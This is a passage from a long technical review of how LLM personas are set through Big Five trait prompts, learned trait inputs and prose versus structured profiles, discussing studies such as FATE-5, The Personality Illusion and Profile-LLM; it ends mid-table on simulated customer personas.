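Every model lost range, and most of the weaker ones lost more than half of it. A developer who fills in all five fields, as most trait schemes require, can therefore expect each to have less effect than a test of single traits suggests. These models are now old, and the best of them lost the least, so current models may lose less.

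### The test on written text

The evidence so far came from validating questionnaires against other questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues recognized that the questionnaires might agree only because they share a format, so they gave four models the 2,250 single-trait descriptions and asked them to write Facebook status updates as the person described. Apply Magic Sauce, a classifier trained on real people's updates, then estimated the writer's personality from the text.

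The average rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the classifier's estimate ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. The lowest single value was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B, and the highest was 0.89, for agreeableness in GPT-4o. This is good evidence that trait levels in a prompt can change generated text as well as questionnaire answers.

The researchers also report that the models' questionnaire scores predicted the personality in their text better than people's scores do, with an average correlation of 0.67 against 0.38. I would not read much into that comparison, because the prompts spread the models evenly over nine levels, up to the most extreme, whereas most people score near the middle of each trait, and a wider spread raises a correlation. The prompts for the questionnaire and the updates also contained the same adjectives.

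The prompt also made the trait easy to show by telling the model that each update must reflect the person's character. The researchers expected models to be less likely to reuse the adjectives in status updates, but the printed samples show some reuse. A character high in openness, whose prompt contains "spontaneous", writes "I'm pretty adventurous and spontaneous". One low in openness rants about liberals, which the researchers suggest may reflect bias in the training data. But their sample prompt for that level describes the character as "extremely socially conservative", so the model may just have been following the prompt.

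### Whether equal steps in the setting give equal steps in the output

Nine levels suggest a dial on which moving from 3 to 4 does as much as moving from 7 to 8. If m(s) is the average strength of the trait in the output at setting s, a proportional dial satisfies

m(s) = a + c·s

for some constants a and c. The rank correlations reported for the status updates cannot test this, because they reflect only the order. PsyPlay's weak results for "a bit" give some reason to doubt that the steps are equal.

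*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) describes Big5-Scaler, a method that puts a numeric trait level in the prompt, along with a definition of the trait and a description of how it shows in behaviour. Cho and Cheong varied one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, kept the others at 50, and had three open models fill in two questionnaires. Most of the Pearson correlations between trait level and questionnaire score were above 0.85.

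This correlation depends on the size of the steps, but it can be high even when a model makes little use of the number it is given. If a model checked only whether the number was below 50, and gave one fixed score for the five lower settings and another for the five higher ones, the correlation would still be 0.87. This two-score pattern could therefore explain a correlation of 0.85, but not the 0.99 that the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 reached for extraversion.

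The results also depended on the questionnaire. With the shortest prompt, the correlation for openness in Llama 3 8B was 0.49 on the BFI and −0.24 on a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. With a more detailed prompt, the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.70 on one questionnaire and 0.03 on the other. In most configurations, a scale from 0 to 10 gave smaller errors than one from 0 to 100, so the larger scale's extra precision probably didn't help these models.

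The effect nearly disappeared in dialogue. Two agents with random profiles talked for twenty turns, and three LLM judges then judged which agent showed more of a trait, or whether the two were equal. Their accuracy ranged from 35.4% to 47.4%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, replaced the words and numbers with a learned input. A small network converts five values between 0 and 100 into 64 vectors, which stand in front of the conversation as if they were words, while the language model's own weights stay frozen. The network learns from two tasks. In one, it has to make the model reproduce dialogue by speakers with known profiles. In the other, it has to make the model give the questionnaire answers that fit the target profile. A second stage trains a small add-on to the model to prefer replies with a high value of

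r = naturalness − λ × (error in the profile a judge perceives)

so that the dialogue sounds natural without losing the trait.

Cho and colleagues tested three open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on two questionnaires that they had left out of training. The correlation between setting and score was 0.97 to 0.99. The root mean squared error between the recovered and target profiles was 18.0 to 25.4 points for Big5-Scaler prompts and 8.9 to 12.4 for FATE-5. Always answering 50 would give an error of 100/√12, or about 28.9 points, if targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100. With FATE-5, equal changes in the setting therefore produce nearly equal changes in questionnaire scores. However, FATE-5 was trained on two other questionnaires about the same five traits, and one of the test questionnaires is an extension of one of these.

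The dialogue test was much coarser. Judges saw two speakers with random profiles and picked the one with more of a given trait. They were right 73% to 76% of the time for FATE-5 and 51% to 65% for the numeric prompts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Human raters, who saw only the Llama dialogues, were right 78.7% of the time for FATE-5 and 73.3% for the numeric prompts. Two random settings are 33 points apart on average, yet even with FATE-5, people misjudged about one pair in five. This kind of test cannot show whether raising a trait from 20 to 30 changes the text as much as raising it from 70 to 80.

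None of these experiments shows that equal steps in a trait setting produce equal changes in the generated text. To test this, a developer could generate replies to the same messages at settings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and ask raters which of two replies from neighbouring settings shows more of the trait. If raters are right 55%, 55%, 95% and 55% of the time for the four pairs in order, nearly all the change happens between 50 and 75, so the setting effectively has two levels. Comparing neighbours also avoids the need for a judge's five-point scale, which may itself be uneven.

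### Passing the questionnaire by restating the prompt

The BFI contains the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative". A model whose prompt describes it as extremely talkative can answer 5 by matching the words, without having to write anything talkative. The IPIP-NEO uses other wording, but Serapio-García and colleagues chose their adjectives to cover the traits and facets it measures, so a model that knows what the adjectives mean can still work out which answers fit.

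Numeric settings make the shortcut even easier. A short program could multiply the setting by 4/100, add 1 and round, reversing the answer for statements such as "I keep quiet". A setting of 80 would give 4.2, which rounds to 4. The program's answers would correlate almost perfectly with the settings, even though it writes no text and so has no tone. Language models do not necessarily work this way, but questionnaire answers alone cannot show whether they do.

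*Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of the gap, although that was not its aim. Its method searches automatically for persona descriptions that bring out a trait strongly. One model proposes new descriptions based on the scores of earlier ones, and the search keeps the best. The scores come from TRAIT, a test that describes everyday situations and offers four responses to each, two typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. An answer counts only if the model being tested chooses a high-trait response to both the original question and a paraphrase.

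For neuroticism, the results on Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Prompt | Questionnaire (1 to 5) | Situations (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 0.16 |
| Portrait built from trait words | 4.32 | 0.25 |
| Description taken from the BFI | 4.08 | 0.43 |
| Optimized profile | 4.55 | 0.87 |

The portrait built from trait words scores almost as well as the optimized profile on the questionnaire, but in the situations it barely differs from no prompt. Part of the optimized profile's lead must come from the search, which used other questions from the same test, but that does not explain why the portrait's results differ so much between the two measures. The pattern is strongest for neuroticism. For conscientiousness, all three prompts scored about 0.92 in the situations.

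*Profile-LLM* also offers a way to set a trait's level by stopping the search early and keeping a weaker description. This worked partially and only for some traits. A developer would have to measure each intermediate description to learn which level it gives.

Conversely, a model can do poorly on a trait questionnaire and still express the trait in its text. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, activation steering on Llama 3 8B did no better on questionnaires than always answering 50, yet judges recognized the trait in dialogue 77% of the time, more often than with numeric prompts.

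### Self-reports and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether the traits that models report predict their behavior. They gave questionnaires to twelve instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tested them for risk-taking, social bias, sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion) and two kinds of honesty. They used human studies to predict the direction of the relationship between each trait and each task. Only about 24% of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of all relationships, significant or not, were in the expected direction, but for nearly all the other models the result was compatible with chance.

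They then added a persona to the prompt. An agreeable persona should make a model more sycophantic, and a self-regulated one should make it more cautious. In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion, and is scored on whether it switches its answer. In the risk task, it chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.

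Han and colleagues used logistic regression to see how well each measure reveals that the persona was present. The coefficient β describes the change in the odds for a measure that is one standard deviation higher. With one way of writing the prompt, it was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, which multiplies the odds by about 52, and 0.03 for sycophancy, which multiplies them by 1.03. Across three ways of writing the prompt the ranges were:

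| Persona | Self-report of the same trait | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

All the self-report effects were significant. The only clear effect on behaviour was a small one, with one of the prompts raising the odds of sycophancy by about 38%.

Han and colleagues conclude that persona prompts change how a model describes itself but leave its behaviour largely unchanged. The tasks may instead have given the traits little chance to affect behaviour. An agreeable person can listen kindly to an opposing view on a moral dilemma and keep their own, and anyone might calculate in a card game with known odds, whatever their personality. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, draw on interactionism, a school of psychology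 which holds that behaviour comes from a trait and a situation together, so a trait may show in one setting and not in another. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports a more radical objection, that traits derived from humans may not meaningfully apply to language models at all.

The choice of tasks strengthens the alternative reading. Han and colleagues tested personas only on sycophancy and risk-taking, which they picked because the earlier results on those tasks had been the most counterintuitive. One would expect a persona to have the least effect there.

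Two additions to the experiment would help separate the readings. The first is a direct instruction, such as "give way when the user disagrees" or "turn over very few cards", to check that the tasks can register a change. The second is to ask people to act out the same persona, to check that the persona is relevant to the tasks. If people give way more often when playing an agreeable character and the models do not, Han and colleagues are right. If people don't change either, the task doesn't depend on the trait. Researchers could repeat the comparison across several situations, from an abstract dilemma to a friend asking for an awkward favour. On the alternative reading, the persona should affect the model more in situations where agreeableness matters more.

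The dispute matters less for tone, because both tasks record the model's decisions, not how it sounds. An internet provider, for example, probably wants an assistant that sounds more agreeable but doesn't give in whenever a customer insists on a refund. *The Personality Illusion* is good evidence against using a questionnaire to predict a model's decisions, but it is weak evidence that trait prompts leave the model's wording unchanged.

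### Role and expressive style

Nagao and colleagues tested how much of the personality in a dialogue comes from the trait setting and how much from the rest of the prompt. GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer in that shop. Its prompt set one Big Five trait to high or left all five unset, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style. They generated 20 dialogues for each combination in each language, for a total of 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the speaker's apparent traits from 1 to 5, based on the speaker's lines.

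The table shows the share of variation in each perceived trait that the three factors explain in the English dialogues (ω², an estimate that corrects for chance). Combinations of factors and random variation account for the rest.

| Perceived trait | Trait setting | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
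| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Neuroticism and openness respond strongly to their own settings, but conscientiousness and agreeableness barely do and depend far more on whether the requested style is rational or emotional. Even with no trait set, the emotional style made the chat partner seem more agreeable, less conscientious and less stable, and the rational style made it seem more conscientious and less extraverted. A developer who wants a more agreeable support assistant might therefore get a larger effect from asking for emotional expression than from raising agreeableness from 4 to 5.

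Role changes how much a trait setting affects the personality a character shows. With no style specified, role accounted for more of the variation in openness than the openness setting did (0.42 against 0.25). The salesperson's personality profiles were fairly similar whichever trait the prompt set, except for neuroticism. Selling in a shop seems to give a character less opportunity to show curiosity than open-ended chat does. Role also altered the effect of style. Emotional style made a highly conscientious character seem less conscientious in casual chat, but not in the shop.

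The shares depend on which trait settings the experiment compared. It used "high" and "not specified", but never "low". Chat models already tend to be agreeable and conscientious, so asking for more may have little visible effect, whereas asking for less might have a large one. In casual chat, by contrast, setting neuroticism high produced the maximum score in every style, so the five-point scale could not show any further increase.

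The ratings also come only from models, and Nagao and colleagues did not compare them with human ratings. A second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed closely with Gemini on neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) but only moderately on agreeableness (0.50), so the small effect of the agreeableness setting may partly reflect noisy ratings.

### Why traits set separately may move together

A trait scheme has five separate fields, but the words used to describe the traits overlap. In the list by Serapio-García and colleagues, "adventurous" marks extraversion, while adventurousness is a facet of openness. The traits are weakly correlated in people too, and a model trained on human writing has probably learned those correlations.

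The adjectives are also flattering or insulting. Those for low conscientiousness include "lazy" and "irresponsible", those for low agreeableness include "dishonest" and "unkind", and those for low openness include "unintelligent". A model that responds mainly to whether the character is likeable would shift several traits at once. This may explain a result from the test with all five traits set. Llama 2-Chat 13B had a median neuroticism of 1.70 when the prompt asked only for extremely low neuroticism, but 3.79 when it also set the other four traits, each of them extremely low in half the prompts. The model may have portrayed unkind, lazy characters as neurotic even when the prompt asked for extremely low neuroticism. Serapio-García and colleagues attribute the weaker control in this test to smaller models' limited capacity to attend to several instructions at once, and both causes could contribute.

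Setting only one trait left the others fairly stable. Conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted the most, but less than when they were set directly. Han and colleagues report larger side effects, for example that a self-regulated persona reduces agreeableness and openness. Their evidence for this is less direct than it sounds, because their regression predicted the persona from all six self-reported traits at once. A negative coefficient for agreeableness means that, among answers with the same scores on the other five traits, those with lower agreeableness were more likely to come from the persona. This can happen even if the persona didn't lower average agreeableness.

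A developer can measure the overlap by changing one setting at a time and scoring every trait in the text. The results form a grid:

M<sub>jk</sub> = (change in perceived trait j) / (change in setting k)

If the fields are separate, only the diagonal entries, where j equals k, differ from zero. The test should also include the opposite direction, since a trait already at its ceiling cannot rise. It should use the product's real role, because the salesperson role compressed the differences so much. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) examine how trait settings affect capability and safety.

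The off-diagonal entries matter if, for example, the support assistant's developer lowers extraversion to shorten its replies. Serapio-García and colleagues' wording for low extraversion describes the assistant as silent, which may help, but also as timid, unenergetic and unassertive, which customers don't want when it is telling them to replace a router.

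## The same persona as prose and as a schema

Replacing a paragraph about a character with a list of five trait levels changes both the content and the layout of the specification. To measure the effect of layout alone, an experimenter has to give the same model the same facts, once as prose and once in fields. Few studies have done this carefully, and several that report an advantage for structure also changed the content.

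### Matched facts in two layouts

Jun and colleagues come closest to testing layout alone. Of their 211 characters, 109 come from well-known films, series and games, and a model generated the other 102. Their schema describes each character in 28 fields, grouped under personal attributes, personality traits, relationships, motivations and abilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rewrote each completed schema as continuous prose, with instructions to leave nothing out.

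The schemas averaged 590 words and the prose versions 600. A model broke each text into atomic facts (the smallest separate claims) and found an average of 148.5 in both layouts. The equal averages rule out a large overall difference in the amount of content, but individual pairs may still differ, because a fact lost from one profile can offset a fact added to another.

Five open models then played the characters in two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. In PersonaGym, a character answers single interview questions, and the judge scores the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities. In CoSER, three characters share a scene for 18 turns, and the judge deducts points for flaws in human-likeness, storyline and fidelity to the profile.

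| Model | PersonaGym, schema | PersonaGym, prose | CoSER, schema | CoSER, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.46 | 4.47 | 22.06 | 22.37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.64 | 4.61 | 34.15 | 31.66 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.55 | 4.54 | 32.30 | 33.84 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.68 | 4.62 | 23.55 | 24.38 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.54 | 4.51 | 40.36 | 39.44 |

The paper's text gives 0.03 as the largest gap on PersonaGym, but its table shows 0.07 for OLMo. None of the PersonaGym gaps is statistically significant. On CoSER, the prose version scored 2.49 lower for Qwen3-235B and 1.54 higher for Mistral Small, and both differences are significant. Jun and colleagues conclude that structured formatting gives no meaningful advantage.

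That is a fair reading of the average, but layout may still matter for a particular model. If layout never mattered, ten independent tests would produce two or more significant results only about 9% of the time, so the two CoSER results could still be luck. A company that runs only Qwen3-235B would want to know whether the 7% drop is real, and the opposite result for Mistral wouldn't help.

Some shifts also cancel out in the averages. With prose, DeepSeek's characters scored 4.40 points higher for human-likeness and 5.12 lower for fidelity to the profile, so the overall score changed by less than one point. Qwen3-8B gained on both but lost 4.19 points on storyline. The pattern differs between models, so it doesn't support a rule such as "prose sounds more natural but is less accurate".

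The PersonaGym quality closest to tone is linguistic habits, or how the character speaks. Prose scored slightly lower on it in all five models, by at most 0.11. Five results would all point in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen. But the two benchmarks have eight qualities in total, and the chance that at least one would show such a pattern is about 40%, assuming independence. The result is worth following up but too weak to act on.

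The test is limited evidence about tone because none of the 28 fields describes how the character talks. The closest one describes how the character expresses emotions. A developer who writes "formal, no exclamation marks" is specifying something these profiles mostly left to the model. Human raters checked other results of the study but didn't compare the two layouts.

Jun and colleagues tested only rich profiles that came from the same schema and had matched content, and they say that format could still matter for sparser or poorer profiles. Their result therefore does not cover the support assistant's schema, which has only five fields and about twenty words.

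Another limit is that a model wrote the prose from a completed schema, so the prose covered the same 28 topics. A person who starts with a blank page may forget to say how the character behaves in an argument, and an empty field in a schema could remind them. Any such benefit would arise during writing, before a model reads the persona, so an experiment that puts the same facts in both versions can't measure it.

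### Changing one field or changing the whole layout

A character's morality affected the same models' scores much more. For four of the five models, CoSER scenes with two or three immoral characters scored 5.9 to 8.4 points lower than scenes with one or none. For DeepSeek, the fifth, the main table gives a gap of 9.22, but the scores for the three qualities average to a gap of 5.22.

PersonaGym also shows a gap, of 0.20 to 0.35 points, but it is less informative. Nearly all of it comes from the toxicity rubric, on which immoral characters scored 1.2 to 1.9 points lower. On the other four qualities, the two groups differed by at most 0.14 points. A model that speaks as a villain would loses points for toxicity, so the gap is a poor measure of how well the models played the part.

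In a further experiment, Jun and colleagues changed the content of moral characters' personas. They rewrote only the field that describes the characters' moral principles, making it immoral while keeping its length and number of claims about the same. Qwen3-235B's score on CoSER fell by 11.55 points, from 38.06 to 26.51. Changing the layout of all 28 fields had lowered the same model's score by 2.49 points.

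Contradiction may explain some of that fall, since the rest of the profile still describes a decent person. But giving an immoral character good principles also creates a contradiction, and that edit raised the score by 2.23. More likely, models resist playing bad people, partly because of how developers train them. In OLMo, the gap between moral and immoral scenes grew from 4.53 points to 7.63 after training on preferred replies.

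The comparison shows that changing the content of a single field can have more effect than changing the layout of the whole profile. However, reversing a character's morals is about as drastic as an edit to one field can be, and changing a favourite food would presumably have far less effect.

### A schema that beat a narrative

In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to favour structure. They had models write the next line of dialogue for characters from sixteen English and Chinese novels, using three versions of each character's profile. The narrative version recounts the character's life through scenes. The card version puts a summary, trait labels and key scenes into JSON. The full method uses a more elaborate schema and adds instructions for the model to treat the profile as long-term memory and work out from the dialogue which part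 applies.

GPT-4.1-mini scored the lines on eight measures from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled its scores to match those of a human rater. Qwen3-8B averaged 7.95 with the narrative, 7.91 with the card and 8.12 with the full method. Across seven small open models, the card scored between 0.04 lower and 0.09 higher than the narrative, and the full method scored 0.17 to 0.50 higher than the narrative.

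The researchers tested the elaborate schema and the instructions separately on two of these models.

| Profile | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 7.85 | 7.86 |
| Card | 7.81 | 7.84 |
| Narrative with instructions | 7.93 | 7.87 |
| Elaborate schema | 7.97 | 8.04 |
| Elaborate schema with instructions | 8.07 | 8.06 |

The schema accounts for more of the gain than the instructions do, especially for GLM. But the schema and the narrative contained different information. GPT-4.1 derived the schema from the narrative, and was told to merge similar scenes into general patterns and to fill in fields that the narrative doesn't have.

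The narrative for Tom Sawyer, for example, describes how he has to whitewash his aunt's fence as a punishment. The schema turns this and similar episodes into a pattern called "Scheming and Improvisation for Personal Gain". It lists cues that should trigger the pattern, such as "boring chores" and "exclusive opportunity", and describes how Tom feigns enjoyment until others take over the work. It also states that he values cleverness above hard work. A model given only the narrative has to infer all of this.

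The card comes closer to changing only the layout, since it keeps the original scenes and adds little interpretation, and it made almost no difference. This suggests that the gain came from telling the model when and how to behave, regardless of formatting. Konnelly and colleagues' comparison of two JSON versions also suggests this.

The card is also an imperfect control because it is shorter than the narrative. English prompts for Qwen3-4B averaged 3,726 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the narrative, 2,866 with the card and 3,038 with the full method. The card therefore left out detail, and that loss could have cancelled a benefit from its layout. No condition tested the elaborate schema rewritten as prose with its cues and priorities intact. If that version also scored about 8.1, the fields themselves would have contributed nothing.

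For Qwen3-8B, the largest gains were 0.36 for anchoring, which measures whether replies hold up when the characters' names change, and 0.31 for enactment, which covers coherence and natural speech. The scores for choosing the relevant part of the profile and for staying within what the character could know rose by only 0.02 and 0.01, although Wang and colleagues write that the improvements often concentrate there. Enactment is the closest of the four to tone, so the method may have improved how the characters sound more than how they use their memories.

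Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper gives no margins of error. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain in all seven small models, though every model answered the same test items and was scored by the same judge. The person whose ratings calibrated the judge also helped design the scoring rules.

The advantage vanished for larger models. GLM-4.7 scored 8.11 with the narrative and 8.13 with the full method, and Qwen3-Max scored 8.08 and 8.07. A capable model can probably infer from the fence episode that Tom will try to trade his way out of other chores, so spelling this out adds little. The gains for small models are a poor guide to current commercial models, which are stronger still.

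### Survey answers and life stories

*Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared two formats using profiles of real people. The data came from 522 Korean adults in their thirties, who had answered 65 questions about their background, income, taste in the arts and social attitudes. They had also said whether they would attend an art exhibition and a concert, first at the regular price and then at a price of their own choosing, and how much they would pay. Three models received each person's profile and predicted their answers about attendance and payment. For later questions, the models also received the person's real answers to the earlier ones.

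In the survey format, the prompt listed the 65 questions with the person's answers. In the storytelling format, it contained an autobiographical essay that GPT-4o had written from the same answers. The table gives the number of people, out of 522, for whom a model predicted everything correctly.

| Model | Survey format | Storytelling format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 5 | 2 |
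| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 23 | 7 |

Choi and colleagues infer that structured information is easier for a model to use and that a story may distract it from what matters. They also tried asking the models to reason step by step and giving them only the relevant parts of the profile. Across the nine combinations of model and method, the survey format did better in seven and tied in two.

The formats were much closer on single questions. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether people would see the exhibition at their own price for 76.4% of them with the survey and 74.5% with the story. With the story, it was slightly better at predicting how much people would pay for the concert (16.4% against 15.7%) and also better at getting both yes-or-no questions about the concert right (52.9% against 46.0%).

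Two formats can differ little in accuracy on single questions but greatly in complete matches, because a complete match requires every answer for the same person to be correct. Suppose a model gets each of two questions right for 50 people out of 100. Half the group matches completely if those are the same 50 people, and no one does if the two sets don't overlap. The survey format seems to have produced more internally consistent imitations of a few people, while the typical answer was scarcely more accurate.

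The comparison also changed much more than the layout. For the stories, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to write a "confessional fictional essay" of about 5,000 tokens, organized as freely as memory. That form encourages invention and is poorly suited to preserving the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" or someone's exact income bracket. The prompt as printed specifies that the essay is about a woman, although 254 of the 522 participants were men. If the researchers used that wording for everyone, the prompt gave the wrong sex for nearly half the participants.

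Unlike Jun and colleagues with their profiles, the study didn't count how many of the 65 answers the essays kept, so it cannot separate the effect of prose from that of lost or invented facts. It is still good evidence for the narrower advice not to turn precise data into literature before giving it to a model. The study also measured predicted purchases, not tone, and a story that obscures someone's income might still convey their way of speaking better than a list does.

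### What removing parts of a profile can show

Meng and Chen ran an ablation on the structured profiles in PsyAgent, keeping the layout but removing or replacing some of the content. Each profile has four blocks of background, such as education and life experience, and eight blocks on how the person behaves in settings like work, family and romance. The score is 100 minus the average difference, in points, between the five target traits and the traits measured by a questionnaire.

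With the full profile, Llama 3.2 3B scored 72.18. The researchers then kept the fields and prompt length the same but replaced the four background blocks with those of someone with a different personality. The score fell to 55.73. Since the layout was identical, the 16-point fall must come from the content. The experiment had no prose condition, so it cannot show whether the layout helped.

PsyAgent's other ablations are harder to interpret. Removing any one of the twelve blocks lowered the score, to between 57.87 and 68.37, but these drops can't be read as each block's contribution, because the same model scored 71.25 without any of the structured profile. The twelve drops add up to 86 points, while the complete profile added less than one point to that score.

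The target for each trait was 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, so a model that always answered 50 would be off by 50, 30, 10, 10, 30 or 50 points. Those errors average 30, which gives a score of 70. The full profile scored only slightly higher, and every incomplete profile scored lower. Removing a block seems to have pushed the answers away from the targets, perhaps because the gap disrupted how this small model processed the rest of the prompt. Meng and Chen similarly caution that the replaced background may have interfered with the target personality as well as failing to support it.

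Ablations can also understate what a part contributes. *Beyond Recall* reports that deleting a single sentence had no clear effect. This is probably because the rest of the text repeated the same information. Suppose a support prompt contains "Be warm" and "Show that you understand the problem". Either sentence alone raises the warmth of the replies by 3 points, and both together also raise it by 3. Deleting only one changes nothing, so testing one deletion at a time would suggest that neither sentence matters, even though deleting both lowers warmth by 3 points.

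The Shapley value handles this case better. This method from game theory divides a joint result among its contributors by averaging what each one adds over every possible order of adding them. "Be warm" adds 3 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 1.5, as is the other sentence's. For a profile with twelve blocks, the full calculation needs 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, combinations, so in practice a developer would sample some of them or remove whole themes at once.

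Ablations of a schema also need to separate the field names from the layout, because the names are part of the content. In `"length": "brief"`, the name indicates that replies should be brief. Without it, "brief" could describe customers' messages. Good prose keeps this information, as in "Keep your replies short", so converting a schema to prose removes the braces but not necessarily the information in the field names.

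A developer could test the two separately with four versions of the same profile:

- fields with their real names
- fields with uninformative names, such as "item 7"
- prose that works the names into its sentences
- prose that gives the values without saying what they refer to

If the two versions with informative names do equally well and the other two do equally badly, the names matter and the layout does not. Field names can also influence what whoever writes the persona includes. A field called `thinking_pattern` in the schema by Wang and colleagues led GPT-4.1 to state Tom's priorities, which were only implicit in the narrative.

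### How much of a profile appears in the output

Layout can affect only the parts of a profile that are expressed in the text, and these may be few. *PersonaCUABench* reports that, on average, 15.4% of the dimensions in a profile were clearly expressed. At that rate, the text would clearly express about four fields of a 28-field profile.

A low share can be appropriate. When a customer needs help with a broken router, the assistant has no reason to mention its education or its taste in music, and mentioning them would be tiresome. A low share also helps explain why layouts that differ on every line can produce such similar replies. It suggests that a developer should check whether a field ever affects the output before deciding how to format it.

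Tone seems particularly hard to change by adding background. Meng and Chen replaced the short persona descriptions in PersonaGym with structured cards that a model inferred from them, and tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On the five-point scale, scores for persona consistency rose by 0.06 to 0.20, while scores for linguistic habits changed by between −0.02 and 0.04. The cards contained far more about each character's life and relationships, and some of this detail influenced what the models said the characters would do, but the characters' way of speaking changed little.

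### What layout does by itself

When a profile is detailed and its facts stay the same, moving them from paragraphs into fields has a small effect on judged role-play, and nobody can yet predict whether a given model will do better or worse. The comparison by Jun and colleagues is the strongest evidence, since it is the only one of the three that checked the facts. The matched comparison in *PersonaFactory* agrees with it. The studies in which structured profiles did clearly better had either added instructions on when and how to behave or made the prose version worse by turning data into fiction.

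None of this shows whether layout matters for short prompts, which are what most companies write. A developer can test this quickly, because converting twenty words between layouts takes a minute. The developer would first have to give both versions of the support assistant the same content, either by adding the paragraph's reasons to the JSON or by deleting them from the paragraph. Otherwise the test would measure the value of the reasons.

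Fields have another use that doesn't depend on the model reading them differently. A program can find and remove a field reliably, which is much harder with a theme that runs through several paragraphs. Jun and colleagues used this to make models play immoral characters more faithfully. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token, once with the full profile and once with a reduced profile that lacks the immoral fields. The method then combines the two:

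z = z<sub>full</sub> + α (z<sub>full</sub> − z<sub>reduced</sub>)

Here z is a token's score, and α sets how strongly to amplify the difference between the two profiles. With α = 1, a threatening word that scores 2.0 under the full profile and 0.5 under the reduced one gets a final score of 3.5. A word that scores the same under both keeps its score. For Moriarty, the criminal in the Sherlock Holmes stories, a classifier removed the field describing his goal of ruling the underworld but kept the one about his self-control, since self-control is not immoral in itself.

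In scenes with mostly immoral characters, fidelity to the profile rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 for Mistral Small. Removing the immoral fields raised Qwen3-8B's overall CoSER score to 24.8, while removing random fields left it at 21.8, about the same as without the method.

The same calculation could in principle strengthen a tone field that a model tends to ignore, by comparing the model's token scores with and without that field, though Jun and colleagues tested only morality. It requires access to those scores and two model passes per token. It also makes the output somewhat riskier. In scenes with mostly immoral characters, a safety classifier flagged 0.69% of Qwen3-8B's lines, up from 0.30%.

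## Checkable rules instead of adjectives

Changing a persona's layout has little effect when the content stays the same, but a rewrite can also change the content, for example by replacing "apologetic" with "hedge often and use many politeness markers". The model then doesn't have to infer how an apologetic person writes, and a program can count these habits in its output. Konnelly and colleagues tested whether models play a persona more faithfully when its description names such habits.

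They work on simulated customers, which developers use to test customer-service agents. The simulated customer is also a language model, usually one trained to be helpful, so a customer meant to be irritable can easily sound like a polite assistant. An agent that copes with eight versions of that assistant may still fail with a customer who is rude.

### One customer described twice

The eight personas range from an Anxious Inquirer and a Frustrated Complainer to a Tech-Savvy Expert and a Technophobe. The other four are a Busy Multitasker, a Vague Storyteller, a Social Chatterbox and a Methodical Researcher. Each has two descriptions. The conventional one for the Anxious Inquirer includes these lines:

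```
"defining_traits": ["Hesitant", "Repetitive",
                    "Seeks reassurance", "Apologetic"],
"communication_style": {"formality": "High",
                        "question_frequency": "High"},
"example_phrases": ["Are you sure this is the right button to click?"]
```

The other description includes these:

```
"epistemic": {"certainty": 2},
"linguistic_style": {"question_frequency": "high",
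                     "hedging_rate": "high",
                     "verbosity": "medium",
                     "politeness_marker_rate": "high"}
```

Both are JSON, so any difference in the results comes from their content. In the version with rates, a sociolinguist set eight features to none, low, medium or high for each persona. The features are questions, message length, hedges, politeness markers, fillers such as "um", words in capitals, internet acronyms such as "lol", and how positive or negative the wording is. A program then measures each feature in the customer's messages, mostly with simple rules and word lists.

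Besides rates, this version gives the Anxious Inquirer a backstory, a habit of holding back details until reassured, and a list of things that make the anxiety worse, such as vague answers. It ends with a block of MUST and MUST_NOT commands, which turn the levels into instructions and forbid the usual assistant behaviour. The experiment therefore compares two whole styles of writing a persona and can't isolate the effect of replacing an adjective with a rate.

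Each customer contacted five agents, in property, healthcare, farming, cars and technical support, and went through the same five scenarios with each. Two descriptions and ten model configurations brought the total to 4,000 conversations, and an ablation added 200. Konnelly and colleagues had 4,103 left after removing technical failures.

### Large gains in six models and none in four

Adherence in the table is Kendall's tau-b between the specified levels and the observed rates, averaged over the features. The AUC measures how well a text fingerprint separates the personas.

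| Customer played by | Adherence, adjectives | Adherence, rates | AUC, adjectives | AUC, rates |
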